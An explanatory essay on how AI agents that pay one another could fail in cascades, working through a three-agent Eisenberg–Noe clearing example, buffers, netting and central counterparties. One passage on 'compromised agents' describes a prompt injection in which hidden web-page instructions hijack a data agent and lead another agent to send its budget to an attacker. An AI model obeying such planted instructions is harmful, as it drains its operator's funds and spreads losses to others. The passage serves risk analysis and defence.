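# Containing cascades when many interacting AI agents transact with one another

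## How AI agents that trade with one another can fail together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering or paying for a service, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its operator. The operator is legally responsible for the agent. Since 2025, a growing number of operators have let agents spend money without approving each purchase, and some of the sellers are agents too. One agent's mistake can therefore cost a firm money even if that firm never dealt with the agent's operator. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures among parties it did not directly affect.

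Banks, exchanges and clearinghouses have long dealt with cascades. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explain that the term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. They judge that research on the same danger among interacting AI agents is only beginning. Finance has tools for containing cascades: money set aside in advance, the cancelling of debts against each other, and funds that many firms pay into. Whether these tools would work among AI agents depends on how agents take on obligations to each other, and on how problems spread between agents without such obligations.

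### What it means for an agent to transact

An agent's authority to spend comes from a mandate. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a report published in September by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, compares it to the mandate a customer signs for a direct debit. The operator sets limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted means of payment, and the agent acts within them. How much the agent decides for itself varies. At the low end, a user names the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only triggers the transfer. At the high end, the agent chooses the means of payment, the timing and the settlement route, and may start a payment on a signal from other software. Most such agents run on large language models, which choose by probability and can decide differently on the same inputs, so a mandate that caps an agent's spending does not determine what it will buy.

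*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) limits its subject to agents that can create or discharge obligations. An obligation is money or work that one party owes another. A program that can order and pay for data is therefore included, but a chatbot that explains a risk report is not, however capable it is. The operator remains the legal debtor, so "the agent owes" is shorthand for a debt owed by its operator.

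In a hypothetical example, a consultancy gives its orchestrating agent a mandate to spend up to $100 on a market study. The orchestrating agent splits the work into parts and hires others to do them. It hires another firm's data agent to build a dataset for $60, payable on delivery. The data agent needs computing time to build the dataset, so it orders $40 worth from a cloud company's sales agent, payable when the job ends. No money has moved yet, but all three firms have obligations: the consultancy owes $60 once the dataset arrives, the data firm owes a dataset and $40, and the cloud company owes computing time.

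The data firm plans to pay the $40 it owes the cloud company out of the $60 the consultancy owes it. Suppose the data firm delivers, and the consultancy's wallet turns out to be empty. The consultancy then defaults, meaning it fails to meet an obligation in full. If the data firm has only $15 in cash, it pays the cloud company $15 and defaults on the rest. The cloud company, which never dealt with the consultancy, is $25 short.

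Much of the current trade between agents avoids such gaps by making the buyer pay first. The most widely used system is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A buyer's software requests a resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary, called the facilitator, checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain. Payments are usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar). Operators load the agent's wallet beforehand, and an agent that pays as it goes cannot lose more than the wallet holds. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) compares this arrangement to an allowance.

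*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how software projects responded to 376 problems that developers had reported with agents of this kind. Where payments had failed, the projects typically fixed this by blocking delivery until the payment had settled. That protects the seller but does less for the buyer, who has paid and is waiting for the work. It suits a weather query better than a dataset that takes hours to build and that someone should inspect. The longer and more complex the task, the more likely it is that one side has done its part and the other has not.

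### How much money moves

AI agents transact very little so far. The Bundesbank describes the market share of agent payments as small and most of the products as being at an early stage of development. The first working applications exist in retail payments, though many are still in tests or pilots.

The transaction counts in circulation sound larger. *Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's report for the trading firm Keyrock, reports 176 million x402 payments worth over $73 million, with a median between one and ten cents. News outlets carried those numbers in May 2026. They also appear in *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry is labelled an "AI hazard", meaning that future harm is plausible but none has been reported yet.

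Even $73 million overstates the trade among agents, probably by a lot. An operator can send money between its own wallets, and because the facilitator pays the network fee, each extra payment costs the operator almost nothing. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. Network fees for all of these payments totaled about $355,583. The researchers checked who had funded each wallet and where the receipts went afterwards. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group. Another 64% stayed inside one cluster of linked wallets, which might be sham trade or a platform's internal bookkeeping. By value, at most $20.3 million could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identifiable service.

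Trade between independent parties can still come from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, and Hodge estimates that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge counts a payer as an agent only if its payments vary in size, so an agent that buys one service at one price is counted as a script. Hodge concedes that this may understate the total. The monthly estimate also matches only the 0.6% figure. At 7.5%, the average would exceed $100,000 a month, which is still less than many individual shops take in.

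All these counts have two limits. First, they cover only payments on public blockchains, whereas an agent that books a flight usually pays by card. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* treats such purchases as a separate kind of commerce that looks much like ordinary online shopping. Second, they record only completed payments, so they miss the outstanding promises through which a cascade of defaults spreads. The recorded payments show little sign of long chains, since the operator-driven activity that Ling and colleagues reconstructed forms separate stars, each around one operator.

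A failure in this market in late 2026 would therefore cost little. Larger failures are worth considering because companies that handle far larger sums have joined the foundation behind x402. It launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to Grigera Naón.

### Four routes by which trouble spreads

The empty wallet in the example causes harm through an *unpaid obligation*. The consultancy does not pay the data firm, so the data firm cannot pay the cloud company. This kind of harm spreads along existing debts, and a creditor can lose at most the amount it is owed. Someone who knew every debt and cash balance could use the clearing equations of network theory to calculate in advance who would be left short.

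A *common shock* is one cause that hits many agents at once. Suppose the orchestrating agent and the data agent run on the same language model, and a faulty update makes both misread prices and pay ten times too much. Neither agent caused the other's error, and the same update may have emptied the wallets of a thousand agents that have never dealt with one another. Gong points out that such shared dependence runs deep, since an agent may rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each of which relies in turn on a cloud service or protocol. The payment asset is the clearest example. Harvey found that 98.6% of x402 payments settled in USDC, so nearly all of them depend on one issuer's reserves, legal standing and technology. The Bundesbank sees a similar trend towards a few protocols, interfaces and platforms.

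Agents can also do damage through a *defensive reaction*, in which parties that have not yet lost anything act to avoid a loss and so cause one. If a rumour spreads that the data firm is late with its bills, the cloud company's agent may demand cash in advance and other customers' agents may cancel their orders. The firm then runs out of money, though it would otherwise have been able to pay everyone. The classic example is a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. The Bundesbank names herding among agents that behave alike as a possible source of systemic risk.

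Reactions of this sort don't require a financial tie. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents rent servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock new customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities order rolling blackouts. Nobody in that part of the story has missed a payment, and every agent has done what its operator wanted. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but the mechanism is coherent, and no one could have predicted it from a ledger of debts.

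The remaining route is a *compromised agent* that corrupts others. A web page with hidden instructions takes over the data agent, which copies the instructions into the dataset. The orchestrating agent then reads them and sends the rest of its budget to the attacker. This can happen because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and does not reliably distinguish them. The change in behaviour spreads through deliveries that may look correct. Visa raises the case of a malicious prompt that redirects an agent's spending and finds no clear answer to who would be liable: the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant. There is also no settled way to reverse a bad payment once the money has moved through several agents.

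A failure can spread by more than one route. If the faulty update empties enough wallets, defaults follow, and news of the defaults may set off a run on firms that never used the model.

### Buffers, netting and shared funds

Financial systems protect against unpaid obligations in three main ways. The simplest is a buffer, which is cash, capital or collateral that a party sets aside to absorb a loss. If the data firm had kept $40 in reserve instead of $15, it would have paid the cloud company in full and the loss would have spread no further. The drawback is that the money sits idle the rest of the time.

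Netting replaces obligations that offset one another with the difference between them, so the parties need less cash even though no new money enters the chain. Suppose the cloud company also owes the data firm $30 for some earlier work. Without netting, the data firm must find $40 or wait for the $30 to come in. With netting, it owes $10, which it can pay out of its $15.

Two firms can net between themselves, but netting across a whole market usually requires a central counterparty (CCP), an institution that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. In the example, the consultancy would owe its $60 to the CCP, and the CCP would owe $60 to the data firm whether or not the consultancy paid. The data firm would then depend on the CCP for payment instead of the consultancy. The CCP carries everyone's default risk and asks each participant for collateral, known as margin, against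 losses on that participant's own positions.

A mutualised backstop is any arrangement in which participants jointly cover a loss that one of them cannot bear. For example, ten operators might each put $6 into a common pot. If the consultancy then fails to pay the $60 it owes the data firm, the pot covers the debt. The other nine operators lose $6 each, whereas without the pot the data firm would have lost the full $60. CCPs run a pot of this kind, called the default fund. They draw on it at a set point in the default waterfall, which is the fixed order in which they use their resources to cover a loss.

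All of these devices work on debts. A buffer pays a debt when expected income fails to arrive, netting reduces it, a central counterparty changes who owes it, and a shared fund changes who bears the loss. They all require someone to be able to determine what one party owes another and when. That is easy for a bond trade but harder for a dataset that its buyer thinks is worthless. Visa notes that the rules for card disputes assume there is one clear order to refer to, which is missing when thousands of small purchases are made every hour.

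The value of these safeguards against the other three routes has yet to be shown, and there are reasons to doubt it for each. A shared fund spreads one member's loss over members who are still sound. If a faulty model has drained all ten operators in the same minute, no sound members remain. If USDC itself has lost its value, so have the buffers that operators keep in it. In a run, a reserve gives operators time and may calm creditors, but a CCP that asks for more margin during the run adds to the demand for cash. Netting does not protect against hidden instructions in a dataset, and a well-filled wallet gives whoever has taken over the agent more to steal. Darius and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse probably does not occur in any other domain.

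## A worked payment network: the Eisenberg–Noe clearing model

The debts between the consultancy, the data firm and the cloud company form a chain, so anyone can work out the losses by starting at the empty wallet and following the chain. Debts can also form a loop, which gives the calculation no obvious starting point. If A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, then what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends, through B, on what A pays.

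Eisenberg and Noe (2001) showed in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* how to determine all the payments in such a network at the same time. Their model has three rules. Under limited liability, no party pays out more than it has. Debts come before equity, so a party's owners keep nothing until its creditors are paid in full. A party in default divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each one.

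Together, these rules mean that each party pays either what it owes or the total of what it has and what it receives from the others, whichever is smaller. A clearing vector is a set of payments that satisfies this condition for every party at once.

### Three agents in a loop

Three agents, A, B and C, each have some cash in a wallet. A owes B $60 and C $40. B owes C $80. C owes A $50 and an outside supplier $60. The supplier owes the agents nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each operator is liable only up to what its agent's wallet holds or receives, as if it ran the agent through a separate company.

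| Agent | Cash | Due from other agents | Owes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $55 | $50 | $100 | $5 |
| B | $25 | $60 | $80 | $5 |
| C | $5 | $120 | $110 | $15 |

Equity is what remains for the operator after all incoming and outgoing debts are paid. At this point everyone can pay. The three wallets hold $85 in total, of which $60 will go to the supplier and $25 will stay with the operators.

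A then misreads a price list and spends $45 on something its operator can neither use nor return, which reduces A's cash from $55 to $10. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm computes what happens next by starting from the most optimistic assumption and correcting it in rounds.

In the first round, we assume everyone pays in full. A would then have $60 ($10 of its own and $50 from C) against debts of $100, so it must default. B and C both look safe, because B would have $85 against debts of $80 and C would have $125 against debts of $110.

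In the second round, A pays out the $60 it has, while B and C still pay in full. B now gets $36 from A instead of $60. With its own $25, it has $61, which is $19 less than it owes. C gets $24 from A and $80 from B. With its own $5, it has $109, which is $1 less than it owes, so B and C default too.

In the third round all three are in default, and each pays out everything it has. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the total payments of A, B and C gives three equations:

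- *a* = 10 + (50/110) × *c*
- *b* = 25 + (60/100) × *a*
- *c* = 5 + (40/100) × *a* + *b*

Substituting the second equation into the third gives *c* = 30 + *a*, and the first equation then gives *a* = 43.33. A pays $43.33 of the $100 it owes, B pays $51 of $80, and C pays $73.33 of $110. No other party can default, so the algorithm stops. It needs at most one round per party, plus a final round to confirm the result, because every earlier round adds at least one new defaulter.

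The supplier is owed $60 of C's $110 in debts, so its proportional share of what C pays is $40. It loses $20 because of a purchase by an agent it never dealt with. The operators lose all $25 of their equity. These losses total $45, which is exactly the cost of A's mistake, so the defaults have only redistributed the loss. The unpaid debts add up to much more, about $122, because that total counts the same missing dollars again at each link.

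### Why there is a solution, and when there is only one

A clearing vector exists for any network of this kind. If every party starts by paying in full, and we repeatedly recalculate what each can afford given what the others have just paid, payments never rise, because less money coming in never leads to more money going out. Payments also cannot fall below zero, so they converge to values at which each party's payment is consistent with what it receives. This recalculation may never reach those values exactly. The round-by-round algorithm avoids the problem by solving the equations for all current defaulters in one step.

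There can be more than one solution when money moves in a closed loop. Suppose two agents have no money and each owes the other $10. The rules allow both to pay $10, each using the other's payment, or both to pay nothing. Eisenberg and Noe proved that the solution is unique under mild conditions. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, use a condition that is easy to check, which is that a chain of debts must lead from every party to someone who owes money outside the network. The example meets this condition because A and B both owe C, and C owes the supplier. About 55 cents of every dollar that C pays leave the loop for good, so payments around the loop cannot fund themselves at an arbitrary level.

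### Default costs

So far we have assumed that a defaulter's creditors receive everything it had. Real defaults destroy value, because lawyers charge fees, creditors wait, and half-finished work may be useless to anyone else. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) adds such default costs to the model.

Suppose each defaulter can pass on only 80% of its assets. After A's mistake all three agents default again, but A now pays $20.53, B $29.85 and C $34.45. The supplier receives $18.79 and loses about $41.20, twice as much as before. With the operators' $25, the total loss is about $66.20. The original mistake accounts for $45 of this, and the defaults destroyed the other $21.20. The losses build up because each agent loses a fifth of an amount that the previous default has already reduced, and C then pays A less.

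Rogers and Veraart found that default costs also allow many clearing vectors to exist, though one is always the greatest, with the highest payments for everyone. Before A's mistake, the wallets held $55, $25 and $5 and everyone could pay in full. With 80% recovery, full payment is still a solution, but so is an outcome in which all three default and pay about $69, $53 and $69. Each defaults only because the others do, and the supplier loses more than $22 although nobody has made an error.

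The round-by-round algorithm finds the greatest solution because it starts from full payment. Real parties might not reach that solution. If each agent waited to see the others pay before paying, the worse outcome could occur without any agent breaking the model's rules.

Rogers and Veraart also study when solvent banks have the means and the incentive to rescue a failing one. In the example, the supplier has an incentive to give B $26.20 and C $5.80 after A's mistake, because it would spend $32 to avoid a loss of $41.20. Both could then pay in full, even with A in default and default costs at 20%. Without default costs, the supplier could not gain from a rescue, because stopping a loss of $20 would cost at least $20. Even when a rescue would save it money, the supplier would have to learn in time about debts between agents with which it has no contract.

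### Where to put the buffers

How much buffer the three agents need depends on its purpose and where it is held. The table compares four ways of adding cash before anything goes wrong, ignoring default costs. Its last column shows a different accident, in which A makes no mistake but B loses $25, all of its original cash.

| Extra cash | Defaults if A loses $45 | Supplier's loss in that case | Defaults if B loses $25 |
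|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | $20 | B, C |
| $20 at A | A, B | $0 | B, C |
| $20 at C | A, B | $0 | B |
| $19 at B, $1 at C | A | $0 | B |
| $40 at A | Nobody | $0 | B, C |

Preventing every default after A's mistake takes $40 at A, the amount it was short in the first round. Confining the default to A takes only $20, which covers the second-round shortfalls of $19 at B and $1 at C.

The cheaper arrangement makes other operators pay for A's mistake. A still fails to pay $40 of its debts, so B's operator loses $24 and C's operator loses $16, which is their entire equity, including the added cash. If the $40 is in A's wallet instead, A's operator bears the full $45 loss. B's and C's operators would prefer this, and it gives A's operator a reason to check what its agent is buying.

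But a large buffer is of little use if the wrong agent holds it. When B loses $25, the $40 at A does not stop B and C from defaulting. The split between B and C confines the damage to one agent in both accidents, partly by luck and partly because they stand between A and the supplier. Default costs reduce the saving from the split. With 80% recovery, confining the default to A takes $32 instead of $20, while preventing it still takes $40.

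Regulators of real networks face the same choice with far more parties. Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, note that there may be several efficient ways to divide the required capital, and that researchers have focused more on how much a system needs than on who should hold it. They propose treating the division as a game in which each bank tries to lower its own requirement while the system as a whole must remain acceptable. They also describe an alternative from earlier work, in which the money goes into a recovery fund and is given to particular banks only after a crisis shows who needs it. In the example, a fund of $20 could pay $19 to B and $1 to C after A's mistake, or all $20 to B after B's. The accident would have to be known to the fund's operator before the payments fell due.

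### How far missed payments alone can spread

The example produces a cascade because its agents have little equity and large debts to one another. Glasserman and Young asked how likely such cascades are in general. Their answer requires only a few figures for each party, not knowledge of who owes whom.

They define a party's contagion index as its outside assets (for an agent, its cash) minus its equity, multiplied by the share of its debts that it owes inside the network. If a group of other parties has combined equity greater than this index, the first party cannot bring down the whole group through missed payments, even if it loses all its outside assets. A's index is $50, because it has $55 in cash and $5 in equity, and owes all its debts inside the network. B and C have only $20 of equity between them, so this condition does not rule out a cascade.

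The same result gives the smallest loss that could bring down a given group. It is the first party's equity, plus the group's equity divided by the share of the first party's debts owed inside the network. For A this is 5 + 20/1, or $25. The bound is exact in this example, because C can just pay its debts in full after a loss of $25, and any larger loss makes both B and C default.

The formula gives reassuring results for banks. Using 2011 stress-test data for the 50 largest European banks, Glasserman and Young estimated that they owed on average 14.9% of their debts to other financial institutions. The average index was 3.2 times a bank's own equity, so a typical bank's default could not cause the default of a group with more than 3.2 times its equity. A's index is ten times its equity, even though A has less debt relative to its equity than many banks do, because A has no creditors outside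 the network to absorb part of the loss. Agents that mainly hire other agents would resemble A more than they would a bank that owes most of its money to depositors.

A second result compares two explanations for the same set of defaults. Glasserman and Young call contagion "weak" if a group of parties is more likely to fail through separate losses of their own than through missed payments from one failed party. They proved that contagion is weak in any network, whatever its pattern of debts, if all members hold equal outside assets and their losses relative to assets follow the same distribution, from a fairly broad family. Contagion may not be weak when members differ greatly in size. The result does not cover the example, because A has more than twice as much cash as B and eleven times as much as C.

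The theorem compares only relative likelihoods, so contagion can be weak in this sense and still do harm. The proof also assumes that the separate losses are independent. If one cause tends to hit many parties at once, they are even more likely to fail directly, and missed payments explain even less. For agents that share a model or a payment token, the theorem is therefore as much a reason to worry about common shocks as to relax about debts.

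A simulation in *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (Li and Yang, 2026) suggests how strong this effect can be. Its banks lend to one another and hold similar assets, and a clearing mechanism based on the models of Eisenberg and Noe and of Rogers and Veraart settles their debts. Raising the correlation between the banks' asset returns from 0.8 to 0.9 increased average defaults from about 12 to more than 58. Splitting one large loss into two smaller ones with the same total reduced average defaults from 12.03 to 1.68, and splitting it into three reduced them to 0.08. Banks in the simulation can reduce their borrowing between losses, but an agent that spends its budget on a faulty instruction within seconds leaves no time for a similar adjustment.

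*Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reviews studies of real banking systems and reports that missed payments alone typically cause little contagion in models fitted to actual interbank networks. Regulators are still alarmed when a bank is about to fail, partly because different channels of contagion reinforce each other. In a study of the Austrian banking system, Caccioli and co-authors modelled missed payments together with forced sales, in which a failing bank sells its assets and pushes down the price of what other banks hold. Even when neither channel alone caused a large cascade, the two together could destabilise the system if the banks' investments were similar enough.

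Falling confidence can also spread losses. A loan to a troubled borrower loses value before the borrower misses a payment, and the lender may have to record that loss at once. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision that roughly two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty risk during the 2007–2009 crisis came from such revaluations and about a third from defaults.

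They conclude that default costs must be quite large before these costs noticeably raise expected losses, whereas a cost of 20% doubled the supplier's loss in the example above. The results are compatible because the example starts from a shock that is already large enough to bring down everyone, while an expected loss is an average over all possible shocks, most of which cause no cascade. Banks with many outside creditors also pass on less of each loss to one another.

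### Dense networks and large shocks

The bounds hold for any pattern of debts, but the pattern still affects what happens in a particular crisis. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares networks of banks whose total claims and debts are all equal, so any difference in fragility must come from the pattern. The networks include a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to one other bank, and a complete network, in which each bank owes an equal part to every other bank.

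When shocks are small, the complete network is the safest pattern and the ring is the most fragile. Suppose a debtor fails to pay $50 and each of its possible creditors has $20 of equity. A single creditor would default, but ten creditors sharing the loss equally would lose $5 each and stay solvent.

Density stops helping once a shock is large enough. If the debtor fails to pay $300, ten equal creditors lose $30 each and all of them default. If the ten instead belong to two groups of five with no debts between them, and only one group has lent to the debtor, its members lose $60 each and default, but the other five lose nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues found that networks of weakly connected groups are much less fragile under large shocks than dense ones.

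Separation does not reduce the original loss. The ten creditors together have $200 of equity to absorb it, which leaves $100 to fall on whoever they owe. The group of five has only $100 of equity, which leaves $200. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, creditors outside the banking network, such as depositors, absorb more of the loss when the banks are less connected. Fewer defaults among agents could likewise mean larger losses for their human suppliers and customers.

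Caccioli describes a related result by Gai and Kapadia, who studied randomly connected banks that each spread a fixed amount of lending over their borrowers. With very few links, a failure stays local. Adding links at first makes a large cascade more likely, since a failure has more paths to spread along. Adding still more makes one less likely, because each bank then lends only a little to any one borrower. However, the average size of the large cascades keeps growing with the number of links. A dense network may therefore go a long time without trouble and then fail almost completely.

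The weight these results deserve depends partly on which creditors are paid first. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a bank must pay its outside creditors in full before it pays other banks anything. They argue that Glasserman and Young's model, where all creditors rank equally, in effect caps the size of shocks and so limits contagion. Glasserman and Young question ranking outside creditors first, because both banks and outsiders hold bank debt and deposits.

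If the supplier has priority in the three-agent example, C must pay it before paying A. After A's mistake, C has only $40, all of which goes to the supplier, and A receives nothing. A then pays $10 instead of $43.33, and B pays $31 instead of $51. Priority makes the defaults among the agents much deeper, but the supplier still loses $20, because it is the only outside creditor and the operators' equity is gone either way.

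Ling and colleagues found that agent payments form separate stars, which is close to the weakly connected pattern. A marketplace where any agent can hire any other on credit would connect these stars. That should make small failures easier to absorb but let large ones spread further.

### How well the model fits agents

Debts between agents are easier to track than debts between banks, and in this respect agent payments suit the model better than bank lending does. Agents place orders through software, which can record the amount and due date of each debt as it arises, and blockchain payments are public. Central banks often have to reconstruct interbank debts from incomplete reports, whereas the operator of an agent marketplace could in principle run the clearing algorithm on its own records every minute.

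A record of a debt doesn't prove that the debt is valid, though. The clearing model takes every obligation as a known number, but if a buyer rejects a dataset, the seller's books show $60 due and the buyer's show nothing. Sun, Wang and Zhou (2025) met a simple version of this problem in *Credit Network Modeling and Analysis via Large Language Models*, where they used language models to build a network of debts from companies' financial statements. The extraction worked well, but if one firm reported owing $5 million and its creditor claimed $6 million, the system could only alert a person to resolve the difference. When the dispute is over work, that person may need days to decide, and other agents' payments depend on the decision.

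The clearing equations also leave out much of what the parties might do. *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (Ghrist, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lists among the original model's limits that the network is static, that each payment is a single number, and that nobody acts strategically. Defensive reactions such as cancelled orders change the debts while the algorithm treats them as fixed. The equations also omit obligations other than money. A dataset that arrives late or contains false entries can harm its buyer by more than its price, and no division of the remaining cash would make up for that. Ghrist and colleagues extend the mathematics to several currencies and to supply chains, where goods flow between parties.

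Prefunded wallets are a closer match. The balance is a definite number, and an agent that pays for everything in advance has no debts. Its equity equals its cash, so its contagion index is zero, and it cannot start a cascade of missed payments however badly it spends. An operator with other assets may top up an empty wallet, in which case creditors can recover more than the wallet's balance.

Once agents do owe each other money, however, wallets create a timing problem. The model lets all payments happen at once, so A can pay B with money that C has yet to send, but a wallet can send only what it holds. Ghrist and colleagues describe a variant by Barratt and Boyd that includes this restriction, so debts may take several steps to settle. In the example, even before its mistake, A holds $55 and owes $100. If the agents make partial payments in turn, A first pays out all $55, gets $38.64 back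 by way of C and pays that out too, then receives another $11.36 and settles the last $6.36. If the software accepted only full payment of each invoice, the debts would not settle. A could pay C the $40 it owes, which would leave $15 in A's wallet, $25 in B's and $45 in C's. The smallest unpaid invoice would then be the $50 that C owes A, so all payments would stop, although each agent's balance and incoming payments would together cover everything it owes.

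## Netting the same network, and when a central counterparty helps

Netting would unblock the payments. Three invoices remain between the agents, and $50 of each only travels in a circle. If the agents cancel $50 from each invoice, A owes B $10, B owes C $30 and C owes A nothing. A can then pay B, B can pay C, and C has enough to pay the supplier $60.

### Three ways to net

In bilateral netting, two parties replace the debts they owe each other with a single debt for the difference. In the original network, A owes C $40 and C owes A $50, so they can net these to a $10 debt from C to A.

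Multilateral netting offsets debts among three or more parties, as in the circle above. *Deepening the Secondary Market*, a 2026 paper on clearing unpaid invoices between firms, distinguishes two forms. Multilateral set-off cancels debts against one another, while a central counterparty (CCP) first takes over both sides of every debt and then nets them.

Portfolio compression is common among dealers in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. *Optimal Network Compression* (2020) defines it as reducing the gross positions in a network while keeping net positions unchanged. A party's gross position is the total of what it owes and what it is owed, and its net position is the difference between the two. In the procedure described by Veraart and Zhang (2025) in *Post-trade netting and contagion*, participants send their positions to an outside service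 and state how much risk they will accept. The service then computes new positions, which take effect only if every participant agrees.

Compression can go further than cancelling loops. After the $50 loop is cancelled, A owes B $10 and B owes C $30, so B would only pass A's $10 on to C. The service can instead have A owe that $10 directly to C. A then owes C $50 in all, B owes C $20, and C has a larger claim on A than it agreed to.

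### The netted network after A's mistake

Suppose the agents first cancel the loop of $50 by netting, and A then wastes $45 as before. A owes B $10 and C $40, B owes C $30, and C owes the supplier $60. A has $10 and pays all of it, $2 to B and $8 to C. B then has $27 and pays it all to C. C has $5 of its own, $8 from A and $27 from B, so the supplier gets $40 and loses $20, as it did without netting.

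The table applies each kind of netting to the original debts. The last column is the version that cuts B out.

| | No netting | A and C net bilaterally | Loop of $50 cancelled | All debts among agents netted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total debts | $290 | $210 | $140 | $130 |
| Defaults | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C |
| Unpaid debts | $122.33 | $105 | $63 | $65 |
| Supplier's loss | $20 | $20 | $20 | $25 |
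| Supplier's loss with 80% recovery | $41.20 | $36.80 | $33.90 | $33.60 |

Cancelling the loop halves the unpaid debts, mostly because it stops the same missing dollars from being counted at several links, but it doesn't recover the lost $45. The three wallets hold $40 after the mistake, and when all three agents default, all $40 goes to the supplier however they have arranged their debts.

Netting does help when defaults destroy value. With 80% recovery, a fifth of the money passing through each defaulter is lost, and less money passes through a netted network. Netting reduces the supplier's loss from about $41.20 to $33.90, saving about $7.30 of the $21.20 that the defaults themselves destroyed in the original network.

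Full netting saves B from default, but the supplier's loss rises to $25 if there are no default costs. Because B no longer has a claim on A, B's operator keeps its $5 of equity, which no longer absorbs any of A's loss. Veraart and Zhang prove more generally that if everyone takes part and the netting reduces total debts as far as possible, nobody defaults merely because others have failed to pay. In the example, the supplier would have to take part too. One such arrangement has A owing the supplier $50, while B owes the supplier $10 and C $10. Only A would default, so the arrangement would look successful if judged by the number of defaults, but the supplier would lose $40, twice as much as without any netting.

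Netting has a clearer benefit when nobody has made a mistake. With 80% recovery, the original debts could also lead all three agents to default with full wallets, each because the others do. Cancelling the loop rules this out. A then has $55 and owes $50, so it can pay without waiting for anyone. A's payment lets B pay, and B's payment lets C pay.

Waiting can realistically lead to the bad outcome. Veraart and Zhang discuss a model by Bardoscia and co-authors in which each bank pays nothing until it can pay everything it owes. They prove that this leads to the worst solution of the clearing equations when creditors recover nothing from a defaulter. Under that rule, nobody in the original network would pay anything, because no wallet covers its owner's total debts. If the loop were cancelled, everyone would pay in full.

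### When netting causes a default

Netting can also spread a loss that the network would otherwise have contained. In the last section, $20 of extra cash, $19 at B and $1 at C, was enough to confine the damage to A. Suppose the operators add this cash and the agents then cancel the $50 loop. After A's mistake, B receives $2 from A, pays its $30 and has $16 left over. C has $6 of its own and receives $8 from A and $30 from B, for a total of $44, but it owes $60. C defaults and the supplier loses $16, whereas without netting C would have paid in full.

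This happens because netting implicitly changes who gets paid first. Without netting, A's $60 goes to its creditors in proportion to their claims, $36 to B and $24 to C. Cancelling the loop settles $50 of B's claim in full before anyone knows that A will fail. B then gets the equivalent of $52 from A, and C gets only $8. The $16 that C loses stays in B's wallet. Protecting both agents would still take only $20, but B now needs $3 of it and C needs $17.

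Veraart and Zhang report a 2022 result by Veraart on compression that only shrinks existing debts. Such compression cannot cause a new default if no participant would have defaulted without it, or if creditors recover nothing from a defaulter. The example meets neither condition, because A defaults even without netting and its creditors recover some of what they are owed. If they had recovered nothing, all three agents would have defaulted without netting, and cancelling the loop would have saved B.

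These results assume the system reaches the best solution of the clearing equations. Veraart and Zhang show that the protection under zero recovery also holds for the worst solution, but that it fails when netting creates or enlarges debts, as in the table's last column.

They call it reassuring that compression among sound institutions does no harm, but the reassurance is limited because the shock in their model comes after the netting. All three agents were sound when they cancelled the loop, but they also need to be sound when the payments fall due, and a marketplace cannot establish that by checking wallets at the moment of netting.

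*TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) describes a mechanism meant to avoid such shifts of risk. Each party must commit what it owes before a netted contract takes effect. If one fails to, the mechanism removes its trades, restores them as contracts between the original parties, and nets the rest again. In the example, A would have had to lock up its payment. If A had made its mistake before doing so, B and C would have got back their original claims on A. The protection covers failures that show up before the money is committed, and the mechanism handles only one or two kinds of interchangeable object, such as a bond and cash.

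### What a central counterparty adds

A CCP would net the debts as fully as in the table's last column. A would owe the CCP $50, B would owe it $20, and the CCP would owe C $70. After A's mistake, the CCP would receive $30 and be $40 short. If it had $40 of its own, it would pay C in full, C would pay the supplier, and the damage would stop at A. If it had nothing, C would receive $30 and the supplier would again lose $25. The benefit here comes from the CCP's money, since compression could have produced the same netting without a CCP.

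A CCP may not net more than the parties could by themselves. Suppose X owes Y $30 for data, and Y owes X $30 for computing time it has already used. If the two net bilaterally, neither can lose anything. If a CCP takes over only the computing debts, Y owes the CCP $30, the CCP owes X $30, and X still owes Y $30 for the data. Y could then lose $30 if X fails, and X could lose $30 if the CCP fails.

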